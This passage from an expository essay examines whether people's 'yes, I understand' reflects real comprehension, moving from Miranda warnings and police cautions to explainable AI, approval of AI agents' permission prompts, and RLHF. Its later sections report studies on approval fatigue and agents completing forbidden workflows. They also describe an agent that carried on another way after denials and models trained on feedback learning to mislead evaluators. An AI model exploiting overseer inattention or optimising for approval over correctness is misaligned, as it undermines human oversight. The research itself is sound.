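American police must tell suspects in custody about their rights to silence and to a lawyer before questioning them, as the Supreme Court ruled in *Miranda v. Arizona* (1966). Suspects can waive these rights only if they do so knowingly. Television has made the opening words of the warning so familiar that many people assume they know the rest.

Rogers, Rogstad and colleagues (2010), in *Everyone Knows Their Miranda Rights*, gave a 25-item true-or-false quiz to 149 defendants in Texas and Oklahoma and 119 students. Nobody read them a warning first, so the quiz tested what they already believed. People who rated their knowledge as poor got 67% right, those who rated it average got 71%, and the twelve who rated it excellent got 73%. Guessing would have produced about 50%. The ratings were slightly informative, but knowing that a suspect rated his knowledge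 as excellent would barely change one's estimate of his score.

Experience didn't help much either. The defendants had been arrested about ten times on average, but their number of arrests had no significant correlation with their total score. About 31% of the defendants believed that police could use their silence as evidence against them, and 69% thought that "I might want a lawyer" had the same legal effect as "I want a lawyer". Of the students, 58% confused "indigent" defendants, who can't afford a lawyer, with indicted ones.

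A suspect who thinks that silence will incriminate him has little reason to use his right to it. Yet Rogers and colleagues report that 944 of 945 sampled warnings didn't mention that prosecutors can't use a suspect's silence against him. A suspect may sincerely say he understands the simple sentence "You have the right to remain silent" while taking "right" to mean only that he has a choice.

When detainees do hear a warning, many miss most of it. *A Comparison of Miranda Procedures* tested recently arrested people in a Texas jail and found that between 27% and 40% understood less than half of each of the harder warnings. More of them failed when they heard a warning than when they read it. Suspects nevertheless waive their rights in about 80% of cases, according to American research that Chaulk cites. Some have good reasons to talk, so the figure doesn't measure misunderstanding, but many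 waivers must rest on a claim of understanding that nobody tested.

Courts rarely hear about these misunderstandings. Richard Rogers informally asked more than 100 public defenders whether they had raised Miranda issues in the past year, and none had in more than 22,000 felony cases. Rogers and colleagues suspect that lawyers also assume their clients know their rights. Most clients would say they do if asked, since only 31.5% of the defendants rated their knowledge as poor.

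In every British interview studied for *Confession to Make*, police had suspects explain each part of the caution rather than just say they understood it, which didn't happen in the American cases. *An analysis of how the police 'caution' is presented to juvenile suspects* (Sim and Lamb, 2018) examined 38 cautions from interviews in England. The young suspects often claimed to understand the caution but couldn't explain it when officers asked them to. The officers often explained it themselves, but not always correctly. Asking for an explanation, which a later section covers as teach-back, can therefore expose a false claim of understanding without correcting the misunderstanding.

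### Saying yes to people in authority

The experiments show that people claim to understand even when they have no obvious reason to pretend. The Queensland students answered in a group session, with no police officer to please, and 139 of 140 still said they understood. A suspect may also say yes because he wants the interview to end, or because contradicting an officer seems unwise. Pressure from authority can hardly raise a rate that is already so high, but it may change who says yes, by adding people who know they don't understand to those who sincerely believe they do.

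Linguists have studied this most closely among Aboriginal Australians. In the early 1980s, Kenneth Liberman described "gratuitous concurrence", which is saying yes to keep a conversation going smoothly or to end it. Eades (2016), in *Judicial understandings of Aboriginality and language use*, defines it as saying yes to a question whether or not one agrees with it or even understands it. She reports that observers have documented a strong tendency to do this in interviews with Aboriginal people since the mid-1800s. A suspect who says yes out of politeness can therefore appear to confess.

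Some answers mislead because of grammar, not because the speaker is trying to agree. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *The Need for Special Protection of Aboriginal Suspects* includes an example from an interpreter of Pitjantjatjara, a Central Australian language. Someone asked "Did you or did you not do that" may answer "Yes", meaning "Yes, I did not do it". The speaker has answered truthfully, but the officer has misunderstood.

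Australian judges have tried to allow for both problems. Under guidelines from a 1976 case, *R v Anunga*, police should have Aboriginal suspects explain the caution instead of accepting a yes. Eades describes how Dean Mildren, a Northern Territory judge, stopped lawyers from putting leading questions to witnesses who were likely to agree with anything. He also told juries that an Aboriginal witness's yes might not mean agreement.

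These measures are hard to apply to individuals. In *Stack v WA* (2004), an appeal court overturned a manslaughter conviction because the trial judge had stopped leading questions to an 18-year-old Aboriginal witness from Perth. Two of the three appeal judges pointed to passages in which the witness had disagreed with the lawyer, sometimes vigorously. Eades replies that the judges relied too much on where he lived, his schooling and his not speaking an Aboriginal language, and should also have asked whom he grew up talking to. But she warns against assuming that every Aboriginal speaker communicates in this way, and the model jury directions she wrote with Mildren are full of qualifiers like "many", "often" and "may". When a habit is common in a group, it makes sense to check whether a member's yes is reliable, but not to disbelieve it for that reason alone.

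Researchers have had a similar argument about people with intellectual disabilities. Carol Sigelman and colleagues asked them pairs of opposite questions and found that many said yes to both, a tendency psychologists call acquiescence. One of their reports, published in 1981, was titled *When in doubt, say yes*. Many psychologists have attributed acquiescence to submissiveness or a wish to please.

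Mick Finlay and Evanthia Lyons objected in 2002 that people also acquiesce when a question is grammatically complicated or asks for a difficult judgment. Someone who can't work out what an interviewer wants still has to answer, and "yes" is usually the safest choice. *Successful interviews with people with intellectual disability* suggests that interviewers' own actions may contribute to errors that researchers had blamed on the respondent, and recommends avoiding question formats that people find hard.

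"Do you understand?" is grammatically simple, but answering it requires a difficult judgment about everything that came before. An easier caution might make a suspect's yes more reliable, but researchers don't yet know how to write one for everybody. Rendall and colleagues gave half of their participants a version with added explanations and lists, meant to be easier to follow by ear, but it didn't improve their understanding.

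## Do people who say they understand an AI's explanation understand it?

Banks, hospitals and factories use AI systems too complicated for anyone to follow step by step. The field of explainable AI tries to make such systems intelligible, for instance by showing a lender which facts about a borrower raised the predicted risk of default. Researchers have often judged these explanations by asking people whether they understand. Some also use forward simulation, a test in which people predict what the system will do in new cases, so they can compare people's claims with their performance.

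Users of such a system have to understand both the explanation and the AI. This distinction didn't matter for the statistics student, because her tutor was right about sampling. But an explanation of an AI can be easy to follow and still be wrong.

### Confidence before and after a test

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the illusion of explanatory depth in people who use explainable AI. They asked participants to imagine lending money through an online platform, where an AI predicted how likely each borrower was to miss a payment. The explanation was a spreadsheet of 16 loan requests, with red or blue shading to show how far each fact about a borrower had pushed the prediction up or down. Having three or more dependents, for example, lowered one borrower's predicted risk by seven percentage points.

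Forty people from a university mailing list took part while a researcher watched by video, and 107 online workers took part alone. They explored the spreadsheet, wrote an account of how the AI worked, predicted its output for new borrowers, and then saw how many predictions they had got right. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 after each step, and the online workers also did so before they saw any explanations. The average ratings were:

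| Stage | With a researcher watching | Alone online |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions without explanations | no such stage | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing an account | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

On average, the watched group got 2.85 of the eight test questions right and the online workers got 2.66, while guessing would have given 1.86. By the end, 63% of the watched group and 72% of the online workers rated their understanding lower than they had when they first saw the explanations.

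The test was strict, since most questions asked people to choose one of five risk bands, and their answers were only about one band off on average. They had evidently learned roughly what the AI counted for and against a borrower. But they had claimed to understand more than that, because the researchers had told them that a 4 meant understanding how important each fact was relative to the others. Vague wording is therefore less likely to explain the gap here than in the studies of zippers.

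The online workers' ratings hardly changed when they wrote their accounts or took the test, and fell by a point only when they saw their results. In the original studies of the illusion, trying to explain was enough to lower people's ratings. These workers may have learned from the score that they were wrong, without noticing a gap in their understanding. The watched group did lower their ratings after writing, and they spent longer on it (11 minutes, against 7 for the online workers), so people may have to put effort into an explanation before they notice what they don't understand. If so, an interface that tests users without showing them the results may not lower their confidence.

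### When the explanation is partly wrong

People who design explanation methods usually score them by how accurately they reflect the AI's reasoning, and assume that higher scores mean users will understand more. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested this assumption with 200 graduates. Each saw a series of wavy lines and predicted whether an AI would put each line in Class A or Class B. A peak at one place in the line made it A and a dip there made it B, while the many similar peaks and dips elsewhere had no effect. The explanation was a coloured band marking the part of the line that had determined its class. The AI was not real, and the researchers had made up the rule themselves, so they knew exactly where the band should go.

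For about a quarter of the participants, the band was in the right place. For the others, the researchers slid it sideways so it overlapped the right place by 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants practised on 20 lines, learning the AI's answer after each, and then predicted 20 more without feedback. They also described the pattern they thought the AI used.

| Correctness of the explanation | People | Average accuracy | Named the right pattern |
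|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | .690 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | .625 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | 2 |

Guessing would have given an accuracy of .50. People given explanations that were 70% or 55% correct did clearly worse than those given fully correct ones, but the two groups hardly differed. The results leave unclear whether an 85% correct explanation is worse than a perfect one. The estimated drop was 6.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a drop of 14.8 to a gain of 1.7.

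The averages don't show how widely scores varied among people given fully correct explanations. Of these 51 people, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 lines right, while many of the others did little better than chance. In the two groups with the worst explanations, nobody got more than 15 right.

Claims of understanding fell much less than accuracy in predicting the AI. Among people given fully correct explanations, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI works, compared with 40% and 37% of those given the two worst kinds. About 38 people in the last two groups claimed to understand an AI that their groups could predict little better than chance.

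These people may have studied the explanations carefully. If the band mostly covers a slope beside the real peak, an attentive user may understand the explanation but wrongly conclude that the AI looks at slopes. She should have noticed her mistake in the practice round, since people in these groups were wrong about half the time. But being right half the time can feel like partial success to someone who forgets that guessing would do as well.

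Participants also rated other qualities of the explanations, such as helpfulness and completeness. No rating's average correlation with accuracy across the four groups exceeded .24. With fully correct explanations, the correlations ranged from .28 to .43. In the other groups, most were close to zero, although the correlation for helpfulness was .25 at 85% correctness and .22 at 55%. Even with fully correct explanations, the ratings correlated with accuracy only among the 23 people who predicted well. Baer and colleagues suggest that self-ratings may be least informative where they would matter most.

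The near-zero correlations in the two worst groups are weaker evidence than they look. When nearly everyone is guessing, scores differ mostly by luck, so they contain little information about understanding that could correlate with the ratings. Twenty coin tosses would produce a standard deviation of .11, and the groups' actual standard deviations were about .13. The 85% group is a better test because its scores varied more than luck would explain, and most ratings still didn't track them. With 51 people, though, each correlation is uncertain by nearly .3 in either direction, and the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

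### Predicting well without knowing the rule

Of the 23 people who predicted well from fully correct explanations, 12 named the right pattern, nine named a wrong one, and two reported no pattern. Luck can't explain many of these good predictions, since someone guessing would get 16 or more of 20 right less than 1% of the time.

They may have learned to match the shape under the band to a label without ever putting the rule into words, just as the boy could use "isosceles" in an argument but not define it. Short answers about wavy lines are also hard to mark, and the two markers at first disagreed on 27 of the 200. But some participants may have had a wrong idea of the AI that happened to give the right predictions for these lines. Their predictions couldn't reveal the mistake, which could lead to wrong predictions on other lines.

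The reverse also happened when explanations were 85% correct. Of the 17 people who named the right pattern, only eight predicted well. The other nine knew what to look for, but the band presumably pointed them to slightly the wrong place. So a correct prediction and a correct description are each only partial evidence of understanding.

### Familiar tasks and familiar feelings

Many AI systems judge things that people also judge for themselves, so users can mistake their own opinions for knowledge of the system. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) asked 200 people to predict how a system would classify the sentiment of sentences. Participants also rated statements such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give". Their ratings averaged 5.39 out of 7, but the correlation between these ratings and how well they predicted was only .05.

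The researchers made the system partly random for some participants. Predictions got worse, but ratings didn't fall. Schuff and colleagues suspect that people relied on their own reading of each sentence and mistook it for insight into the system.

A more elaborate analysis, which allowed for trust and several other factors, did find that people who felt more able to predict the system were somewhat better at predicting it, and that people who trusted it more were worse. A researcher with a full set of questionnaires can therefore learn something from the ratings, but someone who hears only "yes, I can tell what it will do" learns almost nothing.

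Explanations can also affect felt and tested understanding differently. In *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021), people found one type of explanation clearer, but another led to better test scores. A survey of user studies, *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), describes a case where explanations showing a model's inner workings improved tested understanding but had no significant effect on felt understanding. A designer who chooses between explanations by asking users which they understand could therefore pick the worse one.

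### Does talking to the AI help?

People can't ask a shaded spreadsheet what it means, but they can ask a chatbot. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Explanations*, recruited 60 people who had never taken part in research on explainable AI. They showed them explanations that highlighted the parts of a picture an image-recognition AI had relied on. A third of the participants discussed the explanations with a chatbot trained for the purpose, a third talked to an ordinary chatbot, and a third reread the material for 15 minutes. Before and after, everyone tried to pick the most accurate of three AIs from their explanations alone, and rated their own understanding from 1 to 7. Averaged over the four kinds of explanation in the study, the results were:

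| Group (20 people each) | Correct choices before | Correct choices after | Self-rating before | Self-rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained chatbot | 46% | 67% | 3.90 | 5.20 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 46% | 54% | 3.90 | 4.70 |
| Rereading | 45% | 47% | 4.15 | 4.10 |

The trained chatbot improved both people's choices and their confidence, so the two can rise together. The ordinary chatbot produced more than half as large a rise in confidence, but well under half the improvement in choices. The groups are too small to make much of this. Still, judges found about 28% of a sample of the ordinary chatbot's answers factually wrong, and people who talked to it felt that they understood more. (Both chatbots used LLaVA-1.5, an early model far weaker than today's.)

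In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) found that a conversation can leave a misunderstanding in place. They interviewed nine people about an AI that scored applications for a higher credit limit. One explanation was a set of curves showing how an applicant's score would change if a single fact changed, such as the share of bills paid on time. All nine thought the slope or shape of a curve showed how much that fact had contributed to the current score, which the curves don't show.

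A chatbot then offered them other explanations, including one that did show each fact's contribution. One participant read it and said they would rather keep using the curves. The chatbot had given the right information but had not pointed out the mistake in the participant's earlier reading.

The researchers therefore built a chatbot that checks users' questions for signs of misunderstanding. If someone looking at the curves asks which fact mattered most, the chatbot explains why the curves can't show that and provides a chart that does. This resembles the questioner's repair in the conversation about the surveyor.

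In an experiment with 316 people, those who had used this chatbot later answered 76% of the questions about one kind of explanation correctly, and 72% of those about the curves. People who had seen only the explanations got 49% and 40%. Nobody could use the chatbot during the test. The right answer to six of the ten questions was "cannot tell from this explanation". Chatbot users also did better on the other four, which learning to say "cannot tell" more often would not explain.

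Despite this large improvement, chatbot users didn't rate the explanations as significantly easier to understand. Schuff and colleagues cite a similar finding from a teaching study, in which students in active classes learned more than students in lectures but felt they had learned less. The researchers in that study thought the students had mistaken the extra effort for a lack of progress. A user who says an explanation was hard work may therefore have understood it better than one who found it easy.

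Conversation may also matter less than what the chatbot corrects. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) compared conversational help with question-and-answer help and found no significant difference in tested understanding. The two groups got 50% and 47% right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

### Fluent explanations

Language models write smoothly and confidently about almost anything, and people tend to think they understand text that is easy to read. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) argues that chatbots can therefore give users a feeling of insight that makes them less likely to check the advice elsewhere.

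Fluent text raises confidence. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people charts explaining AI predictions, with and without text written by a language model. The text raised felt understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, and raised it most among people with the least experience of such charts. They had the most to learn, but were presumably also the least able to spot a mistake. The researchers didn't test comprehension, so the text may have taught these people something or merely reassured them.

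Some of this reassurance is probably false. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants said whether various explanations helped them understand how an AI had reached its answer. They gave the best ratings to explanations that a model had produced afterwards, independently of the original reasoning. They rated the AI's own reasoning text lowest, calling it helpful in 56.5% of responses.

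People who read an AI's reasoning text can also misunderstand it. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) reports that 80 people tried to identify which steps in such texts depended on which others. They got 29% right, against 25% for guessing, and nobody reached 50%. Even when a large majority chose the same answer, it was right only 40% of the time. Asking several people whether they understand would therefore do little to catch an error they share.

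But fluent explanations can also help people answer correctly. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance test, with help from an AI that was right 60% of the time. Those who also read a language model's explanations rated their own understanding highest and got 72.5% of the questions right. People who saw only the AI's answers got 48.5%, and those who read explanations by experts got 55.5%.

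Readers can check an explanation of an LSAT question against the question itself, but they usually have no such check for an account of an AI's hidden reasoning. This may be why fluent text helped in the first case and misled in the second. Even on the LSAT, people who read the explanations gave wrong answers to more than half of the questions that the AI got wrong.

### Admitting confusion to a machine

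People have some of the same reasons to tell a chatbot they understand as they do to tell a tutor. "Yes" is still the easy answer to "Does that make sense?", and asking for another explanation still takes time. Language models may also do little to uncover confusion. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research showing that they do far less than people to establish shared understanding and tend to carry on as if the user already understood, as many of the teachers in Ingram and Andrews's lessons did.

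The paper also suggests that grounding could lead users to check an AI's replies less carefully. A user who has answered an AI's clarifying question may feel that the two now understand each other. But the exchange establishes only what the user wanted, and the AI can still get the answer wrong.

Saving face should matter less with a machine, because most users presumably worry less about offending a chatbot than about offending a tutor, and they can ask a basic question without an expert hearing it. The conversations that Zhang and colleagues collected fit this idea. Of the 358 questions people asked, 87 were about general concepts, including "What is a deep learning model?" and "What is accuracy?" Many people would hesitate to ask a specialist such basic questions. But the participants had volunteered for a study in which they were supposed to ask questions, and the study had no human explainer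 for comparison.

Zhang and colleagues describe earlier work in which a human expert secretly typed replies that users thought came from a chatbot. Researchers could use the same setup to measure the effect of wanting to save face, by telling half of the users that they were talking to a person.

Removing embarrassment may not make people ask many more questions. Chatbot users can ask in private without trying anyone's patience, but when Xuan and colleagues required them to ask at least ten questions in all, they asked only 11 or 12 on average. They may have been hurrying to finish a paid task, or they may have thought they understood.

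In Chromik and colleagues' study, after exploring the explanations, people with a researcher watching rated their understanding slightly lower than people working alone did. If people had mainly been trying to impress someone, the watched group should have given higher ratings. The comparison is rough, because the groups differed in other ways and because rating yourself on a scale is less awkward than telling someone that you are lost.

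Machines are therefore more likely to help listeners who know they are confused than those who don't. The people in Baer and colleagues' experiment had no tutor to please, and more than a third of those with the worst explanations still said they understood. Conversations with a chatbot also aren't always private, and an employee whose manager can read them may be as reluctant to ask "What is accuracy?" as a pupil in front of a class.

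## What does a person's approval of an AI agent's action show?

The participants in Baer and colleagues' study, who looked at wavy lines, only had to say whether they understood an AI. People who use AI agents must also decide what the AI may do. Agents can run commands, edit files and send messages on their own, but many ask for permission before a risky step, and the user clicks "approve" or "deny". This makes the user an overseer, a person with authority to approve, correct or stop what an AI does.

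People click "approve" for different reasons, and the click alone doesn't show which one applies. One overseer knows what a command will do and wants it done. Another has no idea what it will do but trusts the agent because its last fifty commands caused no harm. A third has a deadline and wants the prompt to go away.

Approving an action also differs from saying that one understands or accepts an explanation. An overseer who answers yes to "May I delete these files?" hasn't claimed to understand anything, and she could understand the request perfectly and still refuse it. Still, approval is weak evidence of understanding for many of the same reasons as a student's "yeah". It takes one click, contains nothing that anyone could check for mistakes, and lets the work continue, whereas a refusal stops it. Embarrassment presumably matters less, since denying a prompt doesn't insult anyone.

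### Understanding the request but not its effects

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measured comprehension and approval together. The study gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each from an agent, half of which would break a rule the user had set. In one scenario, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file called report.csv, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The request is easy to understand and the auditor is an approved recipient, but the request doesn't show what the file contains.

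Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Comprehension | Forbidden requests approved | Permitted requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 57.1% | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact details of the action | 67.9% | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Those details, the user's rule and a log of earlier steps | 76.7% | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
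| The same facts, arranged to show their combined effect | 81.7% | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Groups that understood more approved fewer forbidden requests but nearly as many permitted ones. So when an agent is behaving well, its overseer's approvals will look much the same whether or not she understands what it is doing. These are averages for groups of 20, so they don't show whether the people who understood a particular request were the ones who judged it correctly. The difference in approvals of forbidden requests between the last two rows could also be due to chance.

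Most prompts in real use resemble the top of the table. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), products mostly ask people to approve a raw one-line command, which gives them less information than a plan or a preview of the changes would. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which runs whatever is in the file setup.py. A programmer can understand that command completely without knowing what the code in the file will do.

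### One dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an August announcement about the company's programming agent, describes a much larger test. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing harmful. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The share who refused fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

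The vendor recorded what testers clicked, not what they thought the command would do. Some may not have read it, some may have misread it, and others may have understood it and not cared. The fall in refusals suggests lapsing attention more than lost knowledge, because professional testers are unlikely to forget what a command does by the fiftieth prompt. But Anthropic doesn't say that it chose the moment of the swap at random, so the people who reached 50 prompts may have been fast clickers from the start.

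With this many testers, chance alone could shift the 13.6% by only about two percentage points. Whether the figure applies to ordinary work is much less certain. The testers were in an environment built for the study, where none of their own code was at risk, so they had less reason to be careful than they would on their own projects. But knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product. It published the result to support replacing most permission prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in human review looking poor.

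Anthropic found that people approved 97% of permission prompts in real use. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. These rates don't prove that people were careless, because most commands are harmless. If one command in a hundred were harmful, a perfect overseer would approve 99%.

The same product also asks users to approve plans, and they rejected 39% of those, so they are evidently willing to say no to an agent. Plans presumably come up less often than commands, and people can read them without working out what a line of code does. Users may also reject a plan just to ask for a change. Nobody measured how many plans deserved rejection, so the 39% suggests that users were paying attention but not that they judged well.

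People also refuse more often when prompts are few and describe consequences in plain words. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to decide on every action approved 40% of these extra actions and 94% of the actions the task required.

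Their answers depended on what the extra action was. They approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight 88% of the time, but a public post saying that the user was travelling only 21% of the time. People who clicked without reading would not have produced that difference. But some participants may have welcomed the call, so approving an extra action was not necessarily a mistake. Eighteen prompts are also too few to tire anyone much.

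Another group in Yan's study could set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent asked, they approved 67% of the extra actions. People who want to be consulted evidently don't always scrutinize the requests closely. The comparison with the other group is imperfect, because Yan recruited some of the rule-setters later without random assignment, and they saw only the requests that their rules sent to them. People in every group reported feeling highly in control, including the rule-setters, who let through more extra actions than any other group.

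### Approval fatigue

Anthropic uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Some people stop looking at prompts altogether. Of the 16 users in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of its agent's users have turned off permission checks at some point or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

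In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked software practitioners how they make these decisions. They interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. The participants' answers included all three motives for approving.

In the survey, 73% of respondents said they fully understood what their agents do, but 63% sometimes doubted that agents were doing what they claimed, which is hard to reconcile with full understanding. Almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent, perhaps because an interviewer had just asked them to talk about it. One reported understanding only "observable things", such as the agent's output.

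Trust also affected decisions. 57% of respondents were more likely to grant permission if they trusted the tool or its maker, and 32% watched an agent less closely once it had proved reliable. Both can be sensible, as can reducing oversight when the agent works in an isolated environment where it can do little damage. But people can trust a tool without understanding it. One interviewee trusted the tool but added, "that doesn't mean it does what it claims to".

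People's wish to get on with their work was most obvious when they were busy. One interviewee, who had three hours to deliver some work, planned to run the result without reading anything and ship it if it worked. Another said that having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a faster tool. About a fifth of respondents approved requests by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time.

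These are people's own accounts and are probably flattering. In the same survey, 70% said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 48% said they read the requests carefully. The respondents were also volunteers, many recruited through the researchers' contacts and online forums. Still, their answers suggest that people scrutinize requests selectively, since 77% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. That may help with a prompt that looks dangerous, but not with one that looks harmless, like the prompt for report.csv.

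Salerno and colleagues warn designers against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference. If someone has approved the same kind of command thirty times, an agent that learns from her choices might stop asking about it, although she may only have been tired. Refusals can be ambiguous too, because an overseer who clicks "deny" may object to one command or to the whole approach. After one interviewee turned down several requests, the agent stopped asking and carried on another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limits.

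### Has the overseer learned to trust, or stopped looking?

An overseer may have good reasons for approving more often over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public software projects in 2025. Reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Approvals of human-written code in these projects fell over the same months, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient about everything.

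Yu and colleagues suspect that the rise in approval reflects habit more than well-founded trust, mainly because reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments on the code. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most tended to be those whose comments fell most. But a reviewer who approves code has less to object to, so she would probably write fewer comments even if she read every line. The agents were also updated during the period, and the researchers had no direct measure of whether the agents' code improved. Rising approval could therefore mean better code, earned trust, fatigue or some of each. Telling these apart would require checking whether reviewers were missing more faults, as Anthropic did with its dangerous command.

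### Helping people check an agent's work

If overseers approve bad work because it is tedious to check, a better display might help. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried better displays in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, in three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology firm. The agent searched the web to answer questions or carry out errands, and participants mostly judged its finished work rather than deciding whether to permit a single action.

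In the first study, people used the agent's existing display, a long list of its steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to compare the cost of annual passes and daily tickets to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three people noticed. On another task, someone believed from a log entry that the agent had put three items in a shopping basket, although the basket on the screen held two.

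The second study compared three shorter displays: a flowchart of what the agent had done, a summary with links to evidence, and a list of the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions behind it. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked summary and 65% with the list. Each display came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. A sensible plan can still go wrong at one step, and a flowchart shows the overall plan more clearly than the faulty step.

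For the third study, the researchers built an interface around the list and linked each item to the agent's steps and screenshots. Twelve new people used both this interface and a version of the old one, and each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. The counts in the first row follow from the averages the researchers reported:

| | Old interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
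| Overall accuracy | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Average confidence when they accepted a correct answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The new interface helped people find errors faster, but they accepted just as many wrong answers. The small rise in accuracy, which the researchers did not consider meaningful, came from two correct answers that people rejected with the old interface. A manager would also have learned less by asking people how sure they were. With the old interface, people were less sure when they wrongly accepted an answer than when they rightly accepted one, but with the new interface they were about equally sure either way.

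The researchers suspect that the green ticks beside each requirement reassured people. The ticks were based on the agent's own account, so a requirement it wrongly counted as met still got one. With so few participants, the study can't rule out a useful gain in accuracy, and the size of the rise in confidence is very uncertain. But it provides no evidence that an overseer who checks faster and feels surer catches more errors.

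### Training an AI to win approval

An overseer's approval can also affect an agent's behaviour beyond the task at hand, through training. Developers commonly have people compare answers from a language model. They use these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. The reward therefore depends on what people approve of, which is not always what is correct or informative.

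Suppose people judge each answer by approving or rejecting it. With A for "the person approves" and C for "the answer is correct", the approval rate is

$$P(A) = P(C)\,P(A \mid C) + P(\text{not } C)\,P(A \mid \text{not } C)$$

If 60% of a model's answers are correct, and people approve 90% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones, the approval rate is 70%. The model could raise this to 76% by getting 72% of its answers right. It could also reach 76% without becoming more accurate, if people approved 55% of its wrong answers. Training that rewards approval would reward both changes equally.

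Training keeps whatever people approve of, so the errors most likely to survive are the ones people don't notice. This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone. Similarly, an explanation can win approval by informing people or merely by making them feel informed. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, people preferred after-the-fact explanations, so a model trained on ratings like theirs would presumably learn to write more of them.

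*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that training the much weaker models of the time on human feedback made people approve more of the models' answers, including more wrong ones. The answers hardly became more accurate.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how reliable people's choices between AI answers are. Fifty online workers chose the better of two answers and then explained their choice. Four times per person, the page asking for an explanation presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. In 91% of these cases, they did not object. One person had picked an answer explaining how the planet Venus came to be linked with Lucifer. When shown the other answer, which says that Lucifer is a planet, they praised its "specific and accurate information".

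Some of the workers may have noticed the swap and said nothing. Nine who never objected during the task described it in a questionnaire afterwards, though the questionnaire may have prompted them to work it out. Both causes of a false yes may therefore be present here too. Workers paid to compare chatbot answers also have little reason to remember or defend their choices, so an overseer whose own files are at stake might do better.

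Wu then tested whether a developer would notice bad preference data. Reversing 10% of the recorded choices at random reduced a reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, too little to alarm most developers. When Wu reversed half of the choices, which leaves no information about what people preferred, using the reward model to select answers was no better than picking at random. The selected answer's score still rose as the reward model had more answers to choose from, because the best of 64 scores will normally beat the best of two. The experiment shows that poor approval data can go unnoticed, but because the reversals were random, it doesn't show that models learn to exploit the people who judge them.

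Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that approval fatigue could make the selection problem worse. A tired overseer approves a confident plan that is easy to skim. If the developer counts the approval as a success, training favours more plans of that kind, which are even easier to approve without thinking. Their position paper reports no experiment in which this happened to an agent in use. But the effect requires only that overseers sometimes approve plans without looking and that developers train on those approvals.

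Mitchell and colleagues recommend checking approvals against independent measures of how well people are overseeing the agent, such as whether they catch known errors planted in its work. A developer could then exclude approvals from the training data if they came from sessions in which the overseer missed a planted error. This would reduce the reward for work that merely looks right, but only to the extent that the planted errors resemble the ones the agent makes.

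## How far should a yes move an estimate of comprehension?

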